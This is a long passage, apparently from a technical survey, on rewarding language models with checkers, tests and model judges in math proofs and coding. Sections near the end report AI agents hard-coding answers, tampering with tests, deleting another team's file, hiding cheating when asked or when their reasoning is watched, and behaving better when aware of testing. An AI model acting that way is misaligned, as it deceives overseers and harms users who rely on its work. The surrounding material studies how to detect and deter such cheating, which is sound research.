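As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the judge needed new training data. Shao and colleagues generated many critiques of each new proof and had the second judge assess any that reported faults. If the second judge confirmed enough of the harshest critiques, the proof received the score they gave. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but a proof whose error every critique missed would be labeled correct, and the next judge would be trained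 to accept that error.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Experts graded these proofs, so the results can't be explained by the model learning only how to get high scores from the judge used in training. When the model hadn't fully solved a problem, it also usually identified the real faults in its proof.

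To reach these scores, the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques, before it started revising. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early only if one passed all 64 reviews. Requiring 64 passes is much stricter than the five-way majority vote that failed with GPT-5, but the reviews all come from one model and can all miss the same error.

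### Training on checked proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned by trying to prove or disprove statements in Lean, and was rewarded when Lean accepted its proof. A language model had translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into these formal statements. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because the result is still a definite statement and a valid proof of it is still useful practice. For the 2024 IMO, the formal statements had to match the actual problems, so people translated them by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six.

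A reward for complete proofs gives the policy no signal on problems where every attempt fails. *Seed-Prover* (2025), by ByteDance, reduces this problem by having the model break a proof into lemmas, smaller results that Lean can check separately. To prove that 1 + 2 = 3, for example, the model might first prove that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, then combine them. A failed attempt can still produce proven lemmas, which the model can reuse and combine with lemmas from other attempts. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses Lean to check individual steps during training.

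No experiment here trains the same policy with both a proof checker and a judge, so the contest results offer only a rough comparison. Seed-Prover also proved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, but it needed a separate engine for geometry, which Lean supported poorly. Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam within nine hours. DeepSeekMath-V2 completely solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam.

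Only a few months earlier, formal proving was far behind proving in ordinary language. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language, solved four times as many problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems, as the best formal model in their comparison. Seed-Prover 1.5 then solved 88% of PutnamBench in Lean. By 2026, formal systems were working on research problems. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates problems into Lean and proves them, taking about 24 hours on some open questions.

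A judge needs many passes of a large model to grade one proof, while a kernel needs one run of an ordinary program. But a proof for the kernel is harder to write, because the policy has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip and may have to write missing definitions first. The checker also gives no reward for a correct idea until every detail is in place, whereas DeepSeek's judge would give it 0.5.

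### Whether the statement says what its author meant

When Lean accepts a proof, it settles that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to read the statement to check that it says what was intended. Xena gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it exists, so anyone trying to prove it would eventually discover the mistake.

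A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading version that, in effect, requires the sum of the two primes minus the even number to be 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for 20 and every other even number from 6 upward. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true even though it is not Goldbach's conjecture.

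This matters for training whenever the policy writes both the statement and the proof. If the reward depended only on Lean's acceptance, the policy could earn it most easily by choosing an easier theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that translate written proofs. Such a system can change an argument's meaning until Lean accepts it. One way to prevent this is to use Comparator, which checks a submitted proof against a statement in a separate file and is listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index. If the developers write that file, the policy can't weaken the theorem.

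Bastounis and colleagues also found that the formal proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The formally proved theorem still holds, but Lean's acceptance of the formal proof doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in arbitrary mathematical text is harder than any computational problem. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that a typical theorem is hard to translate.

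The best available count of mismatches comes from Xena, which looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file's headline theorem is only a corollary from the paper. The 13% is not an error rate for automatic translation, since OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and many of the formalizations may have been unfinished. The compilation rate wouldn't measure translation errors either, because the false Goldbach compiles.

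Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the trickiest ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false. The Goldbach example shows why this evidence isn't conclusive.

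### Axioms and mathematics that Lean lacks

A Lean proof can also assume too much, because Lean lets users declare any statement as an axiom and has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the assumptions a theorem depends on, and Comparator can reject a proof that uses any assumption outside a fixed list. Its sample settings allow three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice.

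In *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskrecki teaches students to use this command to distinguish full proofs from conditional ones. But the command doesn't catch every hidden assumption. If a theorem begins "suppose the Riemann hypothesis holds", that condition is part of the statement and won't appear in the list of axioms, so a person has to notice it.

Proof checkers can't verify some other results because nobody has formalized the concepts they use. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib at the time of writing. About 55% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came without any Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI later retracted three of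 those papers because of a sign error, which a checker would have caught but a judge might have missed.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which generalize polygons to any number of dimensions. A polytope's facets are its flat sides, and its diameter is the number of edges needed to travel between the two corners that are farthest apart. The original conjecture said that a polytope with n facets in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with an example whose diameter was about 5% too large. The weaker version, that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter, remained open. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls a public collaboration in 2010 that tried to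 prove or disprove this version.

OpenAI's 57-page preprint disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that Lean certificates cover the refutation and the main bounds. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who works on this kind of geometry, accepted the result because of the certificate, without looking at the proof. A judge's approval of a 57-page argument would not justify the same confidence, given that GPT-5 accepted seven flawed proofs of olympiad problems.

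People still have to read the formal statement, because the certificate doesn't show that it expresses the intended claim. If the statement had mistakenly bounded the diameter by a polynomial in the dimension alone, ordinary polygons would have refuted it, since a polygon with 2k sides has diameter k and dimension 2. Lean would have accepted that trivial disproof. A reader therefore has to confirm that the formal definitions of polytope, facet and diameter are the usual ones, and that the bound involves both the number of facets n and the dimension d. This takes far less work than checking the construction.

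People also had to work out what the result means. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning and scheduling problems, is usually described as walking along a polytope's edges from corner to corner. Huiberts concludes that no version restricted to exact corners can always finish in polynomial time. But Huiberts expects little practical effect, because practical versions don't follow this description closely and the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Kalai reports that mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results.

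## When is the check wrong and the judge better?

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, although the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Answer matchers and test suites are less reliable, and on some tasks they make so many mistakes that a judge grades more accurately. The case for training with judges is strongest on those tasks.

### Answers that are whole formulas

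Matchers rarely accept a wrong short answer, though they reject some right ones. Formulas cause more trouble because there are many ways to write the same one. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studies graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Hugging Face's matcher rejected the answer −4in because the reference answer had the last two symbols in the opposite order and the i in a different typeface. It also rejected a correct infinite product that used m as its index where the reference used n.

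To compare the matcher with a judge, the researchers collected 200 answers on which it disagreed with OpenAI's o3, which also saw the reference answer. Only the matcher had accepted half of these answers, and only o3 had accepted the other half. Two people labeled each answer, and they agreed on 168. Of those, o3 was right about 158 and the matcher was right about the other 10.

The sample includes only answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the matcher's 6% accuracy shows which grader to trust when they disagree, not how often the matcher is right overall. The matcher both accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. Its reported precision and recall imply that it accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those were wrong. The researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, so this count can't show how common such false positives normally are.

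Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on two sets of problems. DeepScaleR contains competition problems, mostly with numerical answers. The Principia Collection contains 248,748 model-written problems whose answers are formulas. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks. The model's average before training was 13.3.

| Grader | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
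|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's matcher | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of grader made little difference on DeepScaleR. On the formulas, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored almost twice as high as the one trained with the matcher, a gap of more than 15 points. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, adding a judge to a matcher gained only 2 points. Training on formulas with the matcher even lowered the policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers, from 12.5% to 5.5%, while training with GPT-OSS-120B raised it to 22.7%.

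GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage, however, because it also wrote the reference answers. It solved each problem eight times, and an answer became the reference if at least five attempts agreed on it. The model also decided which answers were equivalent, and it sometimes equated one answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third. A model can probably apply an answer key more easily if it wrote the key itself. But this can't explain the AIME result, because people wrote those problems and answers.

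General-verifier, a weaker judge, agreed with the human labels on 83% of the 168 disputed answers, far more than the matcher did, but it produced the worst policy, with an AIME accuracy of 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even slightly imperfect graders can seriously harm training. The policy ended up well below its starting level, so it may have learned to exploit the judge, although they do not report examples. The same judge had beaten a matcher on all three of Huang and colleagues' training sets, but that success did not carry over to harder answers.

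### Tests that accept wrong programs

Test suites for programming contests often have too few tests or tests that are too easy. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in the APPS collection are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass in another collection, CodeContests, are too slow.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the most steps right a person can take along a row of squares of different heights without going uphill. A simple program walks right from every square in turn. It passes tests with 20 squares and also finishes in time on long random rows, because each walk soon meets a higher square. But if 100,000 heights fall steadily from left to right, the program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. Only a test designed to cause this worst case exposes the flaw.

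He et al. built a new set of tests, HardTests, and compared it with existing sets on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table shows each set's precision. TACO is another collection of programming problems.

| Tests | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 and above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 39.3% | 10.8% | 51.6% |
| TACO | 53.8% | 17.8% | 61.0% |
| HardTests | 70.8% | 55.9% | 79.2% |

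With TACO's tests, more than four in five rewards on the hardest problems would go to wrong programs, even though *Themis* found that these tests catch 89.3% of wrong programs. (*Themis*, a test generator by Ye, Liu and colleagues, shares only its name with the reward models mentioned earlier.) Both figures can be true because precision, the share of accepted programs that are right, depends on how many programs are right in the first place. If only about 2% of programs are right, a suite that accepts all of them and 10.7% of the wrong ones has a precision of 17.8%.

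A strong judge might do better than such a suite. In Deng and colleagues' comparison on Olympiad problems, GPT-5.5 judged programs without running them, and it accepted roughly 4% of the wrong ones but also rejected about a fifth of the right ones. The programs and problems were different from TACO's, so the comparison with TACO is only suggestive.

The evidence on how much weak tests harm training is mixed. When He et al. trained Qwen3-4B with TACO's tests, its single-try accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 38.5% to 37.0%. They conclude that bad rewards are worse than no training, but a 1.5-point drop reported without error bars is weak support for that. With ten tries per problem, the same model improved slightly, from 56.2% to 57.1%. Training with HardTests' tests instead raised the single-try score only to 39.4%, but raised the ten-try score to 64.8%.

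Ye and colleagues got a better result from TACO's tests. Training with those tests raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 15.9% to 18.7% on LiveCodeBench, and training with their own tests raised it to 20.1%. Tests can also be too weak to provide much training signal. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 10,000 random KodCode problems, so many programs passed that the average reward quickly approached 1. GRPO then had almost no differences in reward to learn from, and the model's average score on several benchmarks fell from 57.2 to 56.7.

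Both teams fixed the problem with better tests rather than a judge. They had models write programs that generate test inputs, then ran known correct solutions to get the expected outputs. He et al. kept an output only if at least 90% of the known solutions agreed on it. This produced valid tests for 81.9% of problems at about 23 cents each. When Ye et al. used DeepSeek-R1 as the generator, their tests caught 95.6% of wrong programs, and a subset of about 20 tests per problem caught 94.7%. These rates may be optimistic because Ye et al. measured them on model-written errors produced with the same method they used when choosing the subset.

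In both pipelines, the model supplies the test inputs but not the expected outputs, so both avoid the main weakness of model-written tests. But the method requires a known solution, which about a third of contest problems lack, according to He and colleagues' figures. The case for using a judge is stronger for those problems.

### Tests that reject right programs

In ordinary software projects, tests are more often wrong because they require something the task never mentioned. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from Python projects. A model writes a patch from the issue and the code, and hidden tests from the project's own fix grade the patch. Those tests were written for one particular fix, so they may reject others that work equally well.

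OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%.

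In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task didn't describe. One original repair fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

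In training, such tests do the most harm when only one response passes by luck. Suppose all 16 patches in a GRPO group are correct, but only one happens to use the name the tests require, `get_annotation`. The update then strongly reinforces that patch and penalizes the other 15 for missing a hidden detail.

A model that remembers the original repair can meet a test's unstated requirements without a lucky guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled that a later version of the Django framework had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't clearly ask for. Training with such tests would reward memory of published code.

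OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Models did much of the auditing this time. An automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then read the code, ran the tests and examined earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task marked 249.

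The engineers were therefore stricter than the agents. They also chose tests that checked too little as the main fault more often, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both reviews looked only at the 286 selected tasks, so neither could find flaws that the filter had missed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

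The best models nevertheless pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

A judge can also estimate a test suite's error rates. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve had a model judge assess patches for 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. By the judge's verdicts, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For Datacurve's own benchmark, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve was promoting that benchmark, and the comparison assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. OpenAI's review by engineers is better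 evidence that SWE-Bench Pro has a serious problem.

### Patches that pass but fall short

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied how many passing patches a project's maintainers would accept. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

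The same maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the models' patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests.

Many of the rejections concerned style or project conventions, which tests aren't meant to measure. But maintainers also found that some patches that passed the tests didn't fix the issue, or broke other code. These are false positives that a developer would want any grader to catch.

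METR found little sign that tests reject valid patches. Its maintainers examined 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's much higher figure is consistent with this, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed and asked whether the tests could reject a valid solution, not whether any particular rejected patch was valid.

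METR's results show that tests measure too little, but the reviewers were people, so the results don't show that a model judge would measure the rest correctly. Mittal and colleagues found that judges and developers differ on things like the length of explanations. The human standard is also noisy, since maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches their own projects had accepted. METR points out that the models, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults.

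### Passing the tests without solving the task

A policy can also pass tests by cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that hard-code the expected answers or tamper with the tests, sometimes after reading instructions not to.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of detecting this. They gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let them see and edit most of the tests. One detector was a judge that read the problem and the finished program. A second was a set of held-out tests, and a third flagged any change to the test files.

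Outright cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each cheated on 0.7% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code on 2.1%. Claude Code also submitted partial solutions to 20.7% of the problems, such as a program that handled small inputs correctly and printed 0 for all large ones.

The other nine problems had tests that contradicted the task or accepted only one of several right answers. On these, Codex hard-coded the expected answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. In one problem, the task is to find any pair of numbers with a certain property. For one input, the tests accept only 20250126 and 1, although the pair would still be right with any positive integer as the first number. Nine problems are a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that tests which reject right answers also make cheating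 more likely.

The judge detected clear cases well, and the held-out tests added little. On the sound problems, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Two were cheats, three were partial solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions, all by Claude Code, passed every visible and held-out test. People reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked the rest, so a cheat that fooled every detector would probably have counted as honest.

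The judge succeeded here because its task was easier. A judge can detect a list of expected outputs in a program just by reading the code, but it may have to solve the problem to decide whether a hard program is correct.

### Cheating by the models of 2026

Newer models still cheat, at very different rates. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

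Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* offers a broader comparison because it measures cheating on ordinary agent tasks, not just coding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from Gray Swan, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article in Ukrainian.

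| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively reports that on another benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In one environment, a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate of the earlier Fable 5.1. A model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested may cheat more in ordinary work than its test results suggest.

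A flawed test suite can do more harm than rewarding some wrong solutions, because cheating that a model learns in training can spread to other behavior. In an Anthropic experiment on coding tasks, a model's scores on six tests of misaligned behavior worsened once it began to cheat successfully, but not in a comparison run that penalized cheating. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat went on to more serious misbehavior.

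### A judge that audits the check

OpenAI and Datacurve used models to find faults in tests, while Aggarwal and colleagues used one in place of a matcher. Auditing tests is the safer use because it can be done before training starts, when the policy can't influence the result. It also requires far fewer verdicts. An auditor has to examine each task only once, while a judge that replaced the checker in DeepSeek-R1's main run would have had to grade 512 responses at every step.

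An auditor's claims are also easier to confirm than a judge's. If an auditor flags tests for importing a function that the issue never names, an engineer can check this by opening two files. There is no similarly quick way to confirm a judge's claim that a long program is correct. If the auditor discards a sound task by mistake, the policy loses only one task to practice on.

Auditing the policy's responses is riskier, but only if the verdict affects the reward. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade samples of responses during training without using its verdicts as rewards, so the policy had no incentive to fool it. An auditor that can cancel rewards does create that incentive. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem with probability p, and the auditor wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts. If a flag reduces the reward to zero, honest attempts earn p(1 − f) on average. A cheat that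 always passes the tests earns m, the probability that the auditor misses it. Cheating therefore pays if

$$m > p\,(1-f)$$

If f is 5% and a policy solves 25% of its problems, the auditor has to catch more than 76% of cheats for honest work to bring more reward than cheating. If the policy solves only 2%, the auditor has to catch more than 98%. The auditor therefore needs to be most reliable on the hardest problems, where honest work brings the least reward.

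Penalizing flagged responses greatly reduces the share of cheats the auditor has to catch. If each flagged response gets −1 instead of 0, a cheat that the auditor misses with probability m has an expected reward of 2m − 1. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p and is wrongly flagged with probability f has an expected reward of p(1 − f) − f. With p at 2% and f at 5%, the auditor has to catch only about 52% of cheats for honest attempts to earn more on average. But some honest attempts are penalized too, so a policy may learn less from the task itself.

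In training runs with Qwen3-4B on programming problems, researchers deliberately left a flaw in the tests. Without an auditor, the policy learned to exploit the flaw in most of its answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor, its verdicts during training were right only about half of the time, which was worse than before training, but it still caught 85% to 95% of the cheats. Penalizing the responses it flagged gave useful protection. When the training code discarded them instead, the policy learned the exploit in two of three runs. Both methods reduced how much the policy learned about programming.

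What the auditor can overturn also matters. Huang and colleagues' policy could earn rewards with gibberish because the judge could accept answers that the matcher had rejected. An auditor that can only cancel rewards can't be exploited this way, because a response still has to pass the tests first. But it also can't reward a correct patch that fails the tests for using the wrong function name.

An auditor may lose some of its evidence as training continues. MIRI cites a finding that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning openly justified the cheat. An auditor that reads the reasoning can catch many of these, but if being caught lowers the policy's reward, the policy may learn to leave the justification out. The model's explanations can also mislead. When peralice first checked the cases a grader had flagged, Fable 5.2's account of its own work made the flags look like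 false alarms, but the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

Training a judge before using it can make its rewards more useful. Aggarwal and colleagues first trained a judge with verifiable rewards, then used its comparisons to reward a policy. The resulting policies did better than ones trained with a rule-based matcher or with judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. But the method still depended on a check to provide the rewards for training the judge.

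## How are checked and judged rewards combined?

Developers who have both a checker and a judge can add the two scores, use the checker's result to determine when the judge's score counts, or use each grader for different tasks. These designs differ in how much harm a wrong verdict from the judge can do.

### Four programs under three formulas

Let c be 1 if a response passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let j be the judge's score, from 0 to 1. The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted sum, where w is the weight of the check:

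$$R_{\text{sum}} = w\,c + (1-w)\,j$$

A gate withholds the judge's credit unless the response passes. One way to build it is to multiply the sum by c:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = c\,\big(w + (1-w)\,j\big)$$

Ranking bands reserve a range of high rewards for passes and a range of low rewards for failures. The judge only decides where within its range a response falls. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a method of this kind from Meta, called HERO. It rescales the judge's scores separately among a group's passes and among its failures, so that u is 0 for the lowest score in each set and 1 for the highest. The reward is then

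$$R_{\text{bands}} = \begin{cases} 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if } c=1\\ -\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if } c=0\end{cases}$$

With α and β both at 0.1, passes earn 0.9 to 1.1 and failures earn −0.1 to 0.1.

Suppose a GRPO group contains Programs A and B from the median example and two new ones. Program C is correct and well documented, and Program D is wrong and has no comments. The judge's scores below are invented, and w is 0.3. The table gives each program's reward, with its advantage in parentheses.

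| Program | Check | Judge | Sum | Gate | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, right and documented | 1 | 0.8 | 0.86 (+1.19) | 0.86 (+1.42) | 1.1 (+1.18) |
| B, right, no comments | 1 | 0.3 | 0.51 (−0.03) | 0.51 (+0.46) | 0.9 (+0.78) |
| A, wrong but documented | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 (+0.39) | 0 (−0.94) | 0.1 (−0.78) |
| D, wrong, no comments | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 (−1.56) | 0 (−0.94) | −0.1 (−1.18) |

Under the sum, Program A outranks Program B, so the update makes a wrong program more likely and a correct one slightly less likely. A failing program outranks a passing one whenever the judge scores it higher by more than w/(1 − w). Here that threshold is 0.43, and the judge scores A 0.6 higher than B. If w is at least 0.5, the threshold is at least 1, so no failing program can outrank a passing one. But this holds only if the judge's scores stay between 0 and 1, and many reward models don't limit their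 scores to that range.

The gate and the bands both keep A below B. But when every response fails, the gate gives them all 0, which leaves GRPO with no training signal, while the bands still rank them by the judge's scores. When every response passes, all three designs still let the judge penalize a correct program. If a group contained only B and C, each design would give B an advantage of −1 for its missing comments.

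### Bands compared with weighted sums

Tao and colleagues compared these designs by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 math problems that an answer matcher could check. Their judge was AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of easily checked problems, and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, 250 problems whose answers are difficult for matchers to check. GPT-4o graded the HardVerify-Math answers against reference answers.

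| Reward | Easily checked problems | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Matcher alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Sum, 10% weight on the matcher | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Sum, 50% weight on the matcher | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Sum, 90% weight on the matcher | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| Bands | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| Bands, with extra weight on some problems | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best weighted sum was only 0.4 points better than the matcher alone, while the bands gained 2.5 points on the easily checked problems and 8.4 on HardVerify-Math. The reward model's scale may be one reason. Its average score rose above 40 in another of Tao and colleagues' runs, and a check worth at most 1 point would hardly affect the ranking when added to scores that large.

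The method in the last row multiplies the rewards by a larger factor on problems where the reward model's scores vary most. In standard GRPO, this factor would cancel out, because it is the same for every response in a group and the algorithm divides by the spread of the group's rewards. The extra 3.8 points on HardVerify-Math amount to about ten problems, so they could also be partly due to chance.

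Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking failed responses. Using the reward model's scores only among those responses raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked problems and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-check ones. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

The large gain on HardVerify-Math did not carry over to a second policy, OctoThinker-8B. Trained on the same problems, it scored 28.4% on that benchmark with bands and 31.6% with the matcher alone. On the easily checked problems, it scored higher with bands, 40.1% compared with 37.6%.

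### Two reward models that picked equally well

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) combined tests with a reward model to train coding agents. They first looked for a way to tell which reward models are safe to train against. A common way to evaluate one is to have an agent attempt each task several times, submit the attempt that the reward model scores highest, and measure how much this raises the success rate.

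Two of their reward models did almost equally well on this test, with improvements of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. One was trained on a mixture of datasets and agents, and the other on a single dataset. When the researchers used them as rewards, the policy trained with the mixed-data model improved smoothly, while the one trained with the single-dataset model became unstable and collapsed.

A small example shows how this can happen. An agent makes four attempts, and two of them are right. One reward model gives the right attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1. Another gives the right attempts 0.9 and 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.8 and 0.7. Both models give a right attempt the highest score, so they do equally well on the selection test. In GRPO, however, the second model's scores give both wrong attempts positive advantages and give the right attempt scored 0.2 an advantage of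 −1.67.

The AUC shows this difference because it compares every right attempt with every wrong one. It is 1 for the first set of scores and 0.5 for the second. Of Shum and colleagues' two reward models, the mixed-data model had the higher AUC, by 0.095.

The mixed-data model was also better calibrated. A reward model is well calibrated if about 70% of the attempts that it scores around 0.7 are right, and likewise for other scores. Shum and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted n attempts into ten bins by score and calculated

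$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{share right}_m - \text{average score}_m\big|$$

where n_m is the number of attempts in bin m. If all the attempts scored 0.9 and only 60% were right, the error would be 0.3. The single-source model's error was about three times the mixed-data model's.

A perfectly calibrated reward model can give GRPO nothing to learn from, for example if it scores every attempt 0.5 when half of all attempts are right. Shum and colleagues' argument that such a model would, on average, produce the same update as true correctness labels therefore doesn't hold in general. Some calibration errors also don't affect GRPO, since halving every score leaves the advantages unchanged. Calibration matters more in a hybrid reward, where halving the judge's scores would halve their weight relative to the check.

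The experiment can't show whether poor discrimination or poor calibration caused the collapse, because the single-source model was worse at both. The two models' training data also had different proportions of right and wrong attempts. The AUC may overstate how well a reward model works in training. Shum and colleagues calculated it over attempts at 500 different tasks, so a model could score higher by recognizing easy tasks, a skill that Chen and colleagues showed is useless in GRPO.

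### Adding a reward model to tests

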